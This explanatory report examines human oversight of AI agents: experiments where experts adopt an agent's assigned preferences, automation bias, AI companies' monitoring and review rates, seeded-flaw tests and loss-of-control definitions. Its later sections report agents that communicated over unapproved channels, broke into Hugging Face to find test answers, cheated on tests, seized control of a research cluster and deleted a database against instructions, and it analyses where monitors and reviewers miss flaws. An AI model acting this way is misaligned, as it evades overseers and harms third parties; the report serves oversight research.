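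## Experiments on people who approve what an AI system proposes

Human reviewers may also approve work without forming a view of their own. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert using it decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous results. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts make those decisions themselves in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026).

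### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 professionals in causal inference, the use of data to establish whether one thing causes another. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

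The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives these examples. Participants could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare the farms' productivity after adjusting for other differences between the farms, or compare the change in productivity over time on farms with and without advice.

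The choice of productivity measure can determine the recommendation. Suppose the advice raises yield per hectare by 5 per cent and operating costs per hectare by 3 per cent. Yield per unit of cost then rises by 1.9 per cent. The threshold in the task was a 3 to 4 per cent improvement in productivity, so the programme meets it on yield per hectare but not on yield per unit of cost.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option a participant's agent would favour. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for that option, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the coin flip or the instructions.

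The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues quote this figure without a baseline, which makes the agent's influence look larger than it was, because an analyst who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it about half the time. Comparing analysts whose agents favoured opposite options is more informative. On average, about 86 per cent chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. The result would be the same if the agent made 72 per cent of the decisions and the analysts made the rest without regard to it.

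Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate of agreement for each decision. Doubling each rate and subtracting 100 gives the approximate effect.

| Decision | Chose the agent's option | Approximate effect of the agent's preference |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight the data | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare the farms | 82% | 64 points |
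| Which farms to cover | 81% | 62 points |

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, where a coin flip had also decided which option it favoured. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, compared with 36 per cent when it did not. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time.

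By then the analysts had a numerical estimate to compare with the threshold, but the agent had already influenced how they calculated it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An approver can therefore make the last decision independently and still have little control over the outcome. At the invented benefits agency, the official who approves a refusal may never learn that the agent treated an unclear letter as missing evidence.

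### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When they had to justify those decisions, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Of those who completed the final questionnaire, 52 per cent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

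This does not prove that they were unaware of the agent's influence. An analyst who has heard a good argument for measuring yield per hectare can repeat it without saying where it came from, especially if asked about the method. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. An organisation still learns little by asking reviewers whether they made up their own minds, because, as Obozrevatel reports, the agent influenced those who felt the recommendation was their own about as much as those who said the agent had led.

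These analysts also had advantages that many officials lack. They knew the field, had the data in front of them, could choose differently at any point and did not have to approve 300 proposals in a day.

### How far the result extends

Because both options were defensible, the trial did not test whether experts catch mistakes. An analyst who followed the agent did nothing wrong, and accepting a sound suggestion from a knowledgeable assistant can be a sensible use of time.

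The agent may also have prevented mistakes. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. But Mediafax notes that these 11 were less experienced on average, and because they had chosen to work without the agent, the differences do not show what it contributed.

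The researchers made the agent's preferences deliberately strong, so an ordinary agent may have less influence. They also studied only one task, one profession and one model. KIberblick points out that they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection registration gives against choosing an analysis to suit the results. This matters more for the uncertain 17-point effect than for the 72-point effect, which is too large for small changes in the analysis to explain.

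In ordinary work, an agent may have a preference even though nobody assigned it one. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents analysed identical numbers that were described as being about different topics. The researchers had measured the agents' beliefs about each topic beforehand and did not prescribe a conclusion. Some agents ran more analyses, chose different statistical specifications or used evidence selectively until it supported what they already believed. A user who expects the agent to hold a different belief may misread its conclusion.

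If many organisations use the same model, its biases can skew all their decisions in the same direction. At the benefits agency, some officials working alone might be too strict with handwritten letters and others too lenient, so their mistakes would partly offset each other. If all eight follow one agent that is too strict with such letters, the mistakes accumulate against the same claimants.

### Automation bias

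Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers can measure it only if they know the right answer, which lets them count overreliance (accepting wrong advice) separately from underreliance (rejecting right advice).

Expertise does not reliably prevent it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms examined cases with and without a computer system that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the system. Six people are too few to estimate the size of the effect among skilled readers in general, but the finding suggests that even the best experts do not always ignore bad advice.

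In another experiment, researchers showed estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it did students'. The students admitted this, whereas most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The doctors were randomly divided into two groups. One group received advice without planted errors, and the other received wrong advice on three of the cases. Average diagnostic scores were about 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. If the wrong advice affected only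 those three cases, it lowered scores on them by about 24 points. The second group scored lower even though all the doctors had been trained to use AI.

Explanations help only under some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they can gain from it. The difficulty of the task, the effort of understanding the explanation and the payment for a correct answer all affected how often participants accepted wrong advice. A maze has one checkable solution, unlike the choice between two statistical methods, and the participants were not officials with a backlog. The result still suggests that an explanation should make checking quicker. A link to the sentence in the doctor's letter that a refusal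 is based on would help the benefits official more than a fluent paragraph defending the refusal.

### One thousand proposals

Suppose the benefits agency's agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and an official rejects 20 per cent of the wrong proposals and 2 per cent of the correct ones. The official stops 10 wrong proposals and approves the other 40, but also blocks 19 of the 950 correct ones.

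| Situation | Wrong proposals approved | Sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 |
| Official rejects 20% of wrong and 2% of right proposals | 40 | 19 |
| Official rejects 60% of wrong and 2% of right proposals | 20 | 19 |
| Agent makes 10 errors, official rejects 20% and 2% | 8 | about 20 |

The value of this review depends on what happens after the official rejects a proposal. If the official's choice is final and reverses the proposal, the agency makes 59 wrong decisions with review and 50 without it. If a rejected proposal instead goes to an examiner who decides the case correctly, 10 claimants avoid a wrong outcome, but the agency has to carry out 29 examinations and some decisions are delayed. When the official's choice is final, review does more good than harm only if an error it stops is at least 1.9 times as damaging as an error it introduces. That could be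 true if the official stops wrongful refusals and introduces small overpayments.

In the last row of the table, the agent has improved. The same official now blocks about ten sound decisions for every error they catch, so a manager looking at the figures would have a reason to remove the review. But an update could raise the agent's error rate again.

To learn any of this, the agency needs to know which proposals were wrong. The official's overall rejection rate, which is 2.9 per cent in the main example, is not enough.

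### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Many governments responded to doubts about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that the evidence suggested people could not do what the policies expected, such as notice an algorithm's mistakes, and that the policies could legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency could answer criticism of an inaccurate algorithm by pointing to the official who approves each decision, and both the agency and the algorithm's supplier could avoid responsibility for the harm it caused.

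In the example above, a minister could truthfully promise that an official approves every decision, even though 40 of the 50 errors go through. If one of those errors becomes public, the official is on record as having approved it.

Green proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the system. Green did not conclude that agencies should remove people and let algorithms decide.

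Defenders of human review can reply that an official may have information the system lacks, such as a claimant's telephone call to say a letter is on its way. A named official also gives the claimant someone to question. Neither point justifies relying on a reviewer who has only the agent's summary and 84 seconds, but both are reasons to try improving the review before abolishing it. Green's second objection is harder to test than his first, because showing that an oversight rule led an agency to adopt a bad system would require knowing what the agency would have done without the rule. Legal duties of human oversight may also require more than a signature.

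Agents make the problem harder because they take many steps before anyone sees a result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that overseeing agents requires more than a human in the loop. They studied oversight in scientific settings and distinguished between auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering the agent while it works. Herdağdelen and colleagues' results support paying attention to steering, because the agent had most of its influence on choices made before the final recommendation.

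### Testing and improving the reviewers

Some workplaces already test their reviewers with planted faults. Pistillo and colleagues mention that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens and records how often they notice them. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results are known only to the tester. These practices show that such tests are workable, but do not on their own show that testing improves detection.

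Pistillo and colleagues want AI developers to plant flawed proposals from agents among the decisions reserved for people and report how many the reviewers override. Outside researchers have tested two developers' automated monitors in a similar way, but no developer had published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the results would probably overstate how many flawed proposals they normally catch.

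The benefits agency could plant 50 faulty proposals over several weeks and intercept any that an official approved. If officials caught 10, the estimated detection rate would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 11 to 33 per cent. That result would be enough to show that review misses most errors, but a sample of 50 would be too small to detect a modest improvement after a change in workload. The agency would also have to plant sound proposals, or re-examine a sample of rejections, to learn how many sound proposals its officials reject.

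Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the case for both options, that experts give their opinion before the agent recommends anything, and that organisations specify which decisions people must make themselves. Their trial did not test these changes, but its results give some reason to doubt that asking experts for their opinion first is enough. Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60 per cent switched when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them. Presenting both cases would address one-sided persuasion more directly, if the agent argued them equally well. The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with agents that must argue for both options, still using a coin flip to decide which one each agent privately favours.

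## Operating records of AI companies that delegate work to agents

The analysts in that trial worked with an agent for about an hour. AI companies have delegated their own research and programming to agents for much longer, and publish more detailed records of it than other organisations do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at once in August 2026, counting only its most-used internal platform. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

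The companies choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. The research group METR has assessed Anthropic's pace of development from inside the company, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying the company "redacted a lot".

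### What the agents have taken over

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, call the gradual delegation of AI research and development to agents "Handoff". They divide it into execution, review and decision-making. Decision-making consists of setting direction (choosing research questions and experiments) and authorisation (approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse).

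| Function | Example at an AI company | Who performs it | Counterpart at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing research code | Mostly agents | Reading letters and proposing an outcome |
| Review | Checking agents' activity for harmful behaviour | Mostly AI systems, with people reading selected cases | Checking the proposals |
| Setting direction | Choosing what to study | People at the higher levels, agents for some experiments | Choosing which kinds of claim to examine for errors |
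| Authorisation | Approving a large training run or a release | People | Approving a refusal |

AI companies have delegated execution to agents more than any other part of their work. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Agents at AI companies also generate and filter training data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much such work speeds up AI development. In one benchmark, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later, but the test does not require them to decide what to study.

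How far Handoff has gone depends on its definition. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defined it as people handing over "significant decision-making power" to AI systems. The November definition also covers work such as writing code, so AI companies have handed over much less by the May definition.

Pistillo and colleagues are inconsistent about how far companies have handed decisions to AI. In their summary, they take the growth in AI-led work to mean that companies increasingly hand off safety assessments and model release decisions. But in their detailed account, they find that decision-making is the least advanced part of Handoff, and that people still set the higher-level direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The detailed account fits the evidence better, because people still assign and approve the work that counts as AI-led.

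They also cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction. They define setting direction to include choosing experiments, so people had delegated part of setting direction and kept the choice of research question.

### A scale from AL0 to AL5

The figures on AI-led work use Epoch AI's scale of automation levels. Epoch AI divided AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks, then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems automate. It borrowed the approach from economists, who track automation by breaking jobs into tasks, and calls its list of tasks a first attempt.

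AL0 means no AI involvement. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while people make the decisions and combine the parts. At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, redirects it when needed and approves the result. At AL5, no person is involved. The benefits agency's agent would be at AL4 for sorting claims if it handled each claim from start to finish and an official approved the outcome. It would be at AL5 for small payments if they went out without human involvement.

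Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. The 26 per cent that Claude led was at AL4, so more than 64 per cent was at AL3. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

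Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. For example, a model might miss a conversation in which an engineer rescued a failing project, and rate the project as AI-led. Anthropic could check for this by asking engineers to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

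The rise may also exaggerate the change in how people work. A small improvement can move a task from AL3 to AL4, so the share can jump when many tasks are close to the boundary. The share also depends on how tasks are weighted. If Claude leads 26 tasks out of 100, and those 26 would each take a person half a day while the other 74 would each take two days, Claude leads 26 per cent of the tasks but only about 8 per cent of the work measured in human time.

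Two measurements are also too few for a forecast. The share would reach 100 per cent in early 2028 if it kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, or before the end of 2026 if it kept multiplying by the same factor. It could also level off once Claude leads all the tasks that are easy to specify. Even at 100 per cent, people would supervise and approve the work, unless some of it had reached AL5.

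### One transcript in a million

At Anthropic, an online system screens each action before an agent carries it out. Raj reports that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions from August, which comes to over 21,000. An offline system later reads transcripts of what agents did and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks. About 50 of the highest-priority cases a week go to a person.

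Anthropic has not published the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the system's flag rate of one to two transcripts per thousand:

- At two flags per thousand, 100,000 flags imply 50 million transcripts a week, of which people review 0.0001 per cent.
- At one flag per thousand, they imply 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review 0.00005 per cent.

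People at Anthropic therefore review about one transcript in every one or two million. OpenAI's reports imply that its monitoring escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding transcripts for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, though the two companies may divide agents' work into transcripts differently.

Anthropic's transcripts seem to be short. If 30,000 agents work around the clock, they produce about 300 million minutes of activity a week, or three to six minutes for each of 50 to 100 million transcripts. A project that occupies one agent for a full day would then produce 240 to 480 transcripts. The chance that a person reviews some part of the project is correspondingly higher than one in a million, but a reviewer who sees a single transcript may miss a problem that develops across several.

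The estimate of 0.0001 per cent counts only dedicated safety review on one platform, so it does not measure how much of Anthropic's research people supervise. It leaves out engineers who watch and correct their own agents, which they seem to do often. Anthropic found that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. However, it has also warned that its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

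The waiting time illustrates the pressure that Pistillo and colleagues derive from Amdahl's law. If people answered instantly, or if nobody had to answer, a session would finish in a fifth of the time. But engineers who run several sessions at once may lose little of their own time waiting, so the company as a whole would gain less than that.

The share reviewed is also a poor measure of control because the 50 cases are not a random sample. If the automated filter is good, those 50 may include most of the serious cases. The benefits agency's officials review every proposal, a share at least a million times as high, but they have 84 seconds for each and may miss most of the errors.

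Some filtering is unavoidable at this scale. If assessing a flag takes 15 minutes, assessing one week's 100,000 flags would take 25,000 hours, which is a week's full-time work for 625 reviewers. But 50 reviews would take only 12.5 hours, so Anthropic could probably do many more.

People do not always have to read what agents write, because a computer can check some of it. OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to finish the text the agents generated. A computer could verify the resulting proof, but this would not reveal whether an agent had exceeded its permissions while producing it. A program also cannot prove that a research direction is wise or that a claimant does not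 qualify for a disability benefit.

### How Anthropic's customers supervise agents

Anthropic also studies how people outside the company direct its agents. In 2026 it published an analysis of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code's users work with it for an average of 20 hours a week, so even a small lapse in supervision could affect a lot of work.

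The data average 1.7 sessions per person, so they are better for comparing users than for following one user over time. The benefits agency would need many sessions from the same officials to learn whether they check less after months of good proposals. The data also cover only interactive sessions, which excludes agents that run overnight while their users sleep. Lapses in supervision may matter more for those agents.

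Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 86 per cent of organisations used coding agents for production code (the software they run), and that 42 per cent trusted agents to lead development work with human oversight. Leading work under human oversight is close to AL4.

The 42 per cent, like McKinsey's figure, is a share of organisations, so it cannot be compared with the 26 per cent for Anthropic's own work. "Human oversight" could mean that an engineer tests every change or that a manager reads a weekly summary. Anthropic also sells these agents, so it benefits if potential customers believe that others trust them.

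### Planting faults to find the miss rate

Reading a random sample of transcripts is a poor way to estimate how many problems go unnoticed. If reviewers read 50 random transcripts and find nothing wrong, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share with a problem is still about 6 per cent, or nearly three million of 50 million transcripts. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 transcripts without finding a problem.

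A seeded-flaw test avoids this difficulty because the testers know how many flaws they planted. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way into a system, across all agent activity. They would then measure the miss rate, the share of flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 flaws, some are missed at each stage. The monitors cover the platforms that contain 95 per cent of the flaws, and they flag 90 per cent of those. The automated filter passes 60 per cent of the flagged cases to people, who recognise 80 per cent of them. People therefore recognise about 410 of the 1,000 flaws.

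| Stage | Flaws remaining | Flaws lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Testers plant the flaws | 1,000 | – |
| Monitors cover the platform | 950 | 50 |
| Monitors flag the flaw | 855 | 95 |
| Filter passes it to a person | 513 | 342 |
| Person recognises it | 410 | 103 |

People recognise 41 per cent of the planted flaws, although each stage except the filter works at least 80 per cent of the time. Raising the monitors' detection rate from 90 to 99 per cent would increase the share recognised to 45 per cent, while raising the filter's rate from 60 to 90 per cent would increase it to 62 per cent. A company that tested only its monitors would therefore work on them instead of the filter, where improvement would help more.

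The definition of a miss also needs to be more precise. In one passage, Pistillo and colleagues define missed flaws as those that "neither AI monitors nor human personnel identify". The miss rate in the example is 14.5 per cent if a monitor's flag counts as identification, and 59 per cent if a person has to recognise the flaw. The second definition is more useful, because a flag that nobody acts on does not stop an agent unless the monitor can itself block the action.

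A large test would also overload the reviewers. At 50 cases a week, they would need more than ten weeks to review the 513 cases in the example, with no time for other cases. Anthropic would have to use fewer flaws, spread them over a longer period or hire more reviewers. It has said that it did not extensively evaluate the human review or the AI-written summaries of flagged transcripts that precede it. The summaries should be tested separately, because a reviewer may have little chance of spotting a flaw that a summary omits.

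### From the agent's action to the remedy

A reviewer who recognises every problem may still act too late. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from the start of review to an adequate remedy.

In a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company ended the run 2.5 hours after that. This took up to 168 minutes in total, 89 per cent of it after the review began, so an instant flag would have saved at most 15 minutes.

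OpenAI's target seems to be much shorter. Pistillo and colleagues infer from its documents that reviewers should either quickly dismiss a flag as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. That may be fast enough to discover a pattern of bad behaviour but too slow to interrupt an agent.

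If the benefits agency took 168 minutes to stop a faulty agent, the agent would process 960 claims in the meantime. The agency could reduce the damage by letting the reviewer pause the agent immediately and investigate afterwards, though a false alarm would then delay some claims.

A surge of flags could lengthen the delay. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can process only 50 a week. Clearing them would take almost two years. If the usual 50 new flags kept arriving every week, the backlog would never shrink.

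This calculation assumes that Anthropic's reviewers could handle no more cases than they do in a normal week. Twenty full-time reviewers spending 15 minutes on each flag could assess 3,200 a week and finish in less than two weeks. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up its reviews in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident.

Another 5,000 flags would increase Anthropic's weekly total by only 5 per cent, and at the usual rate the filter would pass two or three of them to a person. Reviewers would face a backlog if all 5,000 were serious, or if the company had lost confidence in the filter. The backlog would be most dangerous if the agents were still running. A company that can suspend all its agents can read the flags afterwards, although this would interrupt its own research.

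Companies may be tempted to shorten their average delay by letting AI systems resolve flags without human review. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report such cases separately.

### Resources and reserved decisions

To track who sets the direction of research, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish automation levels for each kind of task and to identify lines of research in which AI leads every task. The overall share of tasks led by AI can hide such lines. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI may lead two or three tasks in every line, or every task in two lines and six in a third. The overall share is the same, but in the second case two lines run almost without human participation.

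What agents can do with this freedom depends on their resources. An agent that makes code run faster on existing chips can affect the cost of a model. An agent with access to training runs and evaluations could influence how the next model behaves and whether anyone notices its faults. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments without approval, and their access to training runs and evaluations.

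A limit for each agent is not enough if agents can coordinate. Suppose each of 30,000 agents may use one chip for ten hours a day without approval. Together they could use 300,000 chip-hours a day, as much as 12,500 chips running around the clock. The benefits agency would need a similar limit on its agent's total daily payments, because many small payments can add up to a large loss.

Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week in July 2026 went to safety work. For the AI-driven part of that research, the share was about 12 per cent. Neither figure measures how much of the computing power agents themselves could allocate.

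For authorisation, Pistillo and colleagues ask companies to list their non-delegable decisions, which they commit to leaving to people, and to disclose any case in which an agent made such a decision anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, without specifying which.

The most important of these decisions are so rare that it would be hard to measure what share of planted proposals people reject. If senior managers at an AI company received five planted proposals in a year and rejected four, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rejection rate would run from about 28 to 99 per cent, which is compatible with both careful review and frequent rubber-stamping. A company could collect enough data on routine approvals of experiments, but managers may treat those less carefully than the release of a new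 model. It could rehearse release decisions with invented test results, although managers might behave differently if they knew that nothing was at stake.

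## Incident reports and how the loss of control is graded

AI companies' operating records cover millions of routine actions, while incident reports describe the few occasions when an agent took an unauthorised action and someone noticed. OpenAI, Anthropic and several others published such reports in 2026. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) recounts that a United Nations scientific panel treated the largest case as an early warning of loss of human control. How serious these cases were depends partly on what counts as loss of control, and definitions vary widely.

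### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

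An event's place on the scale depends on its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). Suppose the agent at the invented benefits agency wrongly stops 500 disability payments. The severity is the hardship this causes the 500 claimants. The persistence depends on how long officials need to stop the agent and cancel the orders it has already sent, but not on how long the claimants take to recover from a missed rent payment.

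Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a stand-in for both measures. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them detailed enough to estimate a cost. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in human extinction. The least costly came to about $30 billion. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at $1.4 billion by adjusting a threshold from a 2011 American risk assessment for inflation. That assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion.

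One grading method converts costs into scores with the formula 100 × log(cost) / log($550 trillion). A loss of $1 million scores 41, while a loss 1,400 times as large, $1.4 billion, scores 62.

The paper's graph uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so it cannot show an event that causes little harm but is hard to stop. The paper treats the two measures as nearly equivalent for the 12 scenarios. That is plausible for a pandemic, but less so for an agent that keeps regaining access to a computer system without doing much harm.

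The $1.4 billion boundary is also better suited to a country than to a single organisation. If the benefits agency's agent wrongly paid out $1,000 on each of its 2,400 daily claims, the losses would take 583 working days to reach the boundary. The agency could therefore lose control of all its decisions for two years and the incident would still be graded only as a deviation. The scale does not cover rubber-stamping, because Stix and colleagues leave out the gradual disempowerment of people as too uncertain.

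### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Researchers disagree about which abilities an AI system would need to cause a serious loss of control, and how strong they would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on three factors outside the model, which an organisation can change before that debate is settled. The deployment context is the system's task and setting. Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, such as internet access, and permissions are what it is allowed to do with them.

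| Factor | The benefits agency's agent | One way to limit harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Sorts claims at an agency whose payments people live on | Use the agent for new claims but not for stopping existing payments |
| Affordances | Connections to the claims database, the payment system and email | Remove the email connection if sorting does not require it |
| Permissions | May read claims and propose outcomes | Make the software block any change to a record |

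The same setting can be safe for one task and dangerous for another. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that transcribes a military archive with one that helps select targets. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe damage and complexity or lack of time would help its effects spread. At the benefits agency, the effects of a wrongful refusal might spread if another office automatically ended the claimant's housing support in response.

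An agent's affordances often let it do more than anyone intended. The agency may connect its agent to the payment system only to look up earlier payments, but the agent could use the same connection to send an instruction to pay. Stix and colleagues advise asking first whether the task requires the connection, then listing everything the connection makes possible, and finally using permissions to block what the task does not need. If the agency copied the payment history into the claims database every night, it could remove the connection.

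These limits make an agent less useful, because it has fewer tools and permissions. Stix and colleagues also expect that more capable systems may one day persuade poorly informed users to give them wider access. An official with a growing backlog might widen the access without any persuasion.

### Definitions that disagree about the same case

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control as the risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report uses a much narrower definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

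California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models have to report. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines the term much more broadly, to include any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended.

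In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data of a service, despite instructions to change nothing. The incident counts as loss of control on a literal reading of the European code, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. It does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was simple, or the Californian one, because nobody was hurt.

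Stix and colleagues doubt that the European code's drafters wanted to include such a case. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a significant effect on the Union's market, and one deleted database has no such effect. That reading seems right for a code that tells developers which large risks to assess. But an organisation is better off using the literal reading for its own incident log, because a deleted database can reveal a fault in the organisation's permissions long before anyone is hurt.

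### Agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest known incident began in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages over an unapproved channel. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

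The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with its public models or datasets. The company detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that its models were behind the intrusion and that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it.

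OpenAI could have found out much earlier what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents sent the first unapproved message on 12 May, and an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and unknowingly wiped the message channel, but the people in charge of the repair did not know what the internal team had seen. The agents had a new channel by 8 July. Their activity was discovered only after an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. By then they had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

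OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs of its most advanced models. It lists both among the consequences but does not estimate their cost, and it says the events did not affect customer data.

The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although this could not raise their scores. Most of them had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them.

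| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Access to some internal datasets and credentials |
| Australian government portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | Access to the portal, though its seriousness is in dispute |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Late July | Unauthorised access to real systems |

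In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent under evaluation reached a government portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI took 54 days to notice and another 44 to disclose it. Bouke describes the target as a statistics portal and cites a news report of growing doubts about whether the agent had hacked it. The type of portal matters for the grade because access to general statistics would do far less harm than access to patients' records. Bouke's audit does not give the cost or duration of the access.

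Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet.

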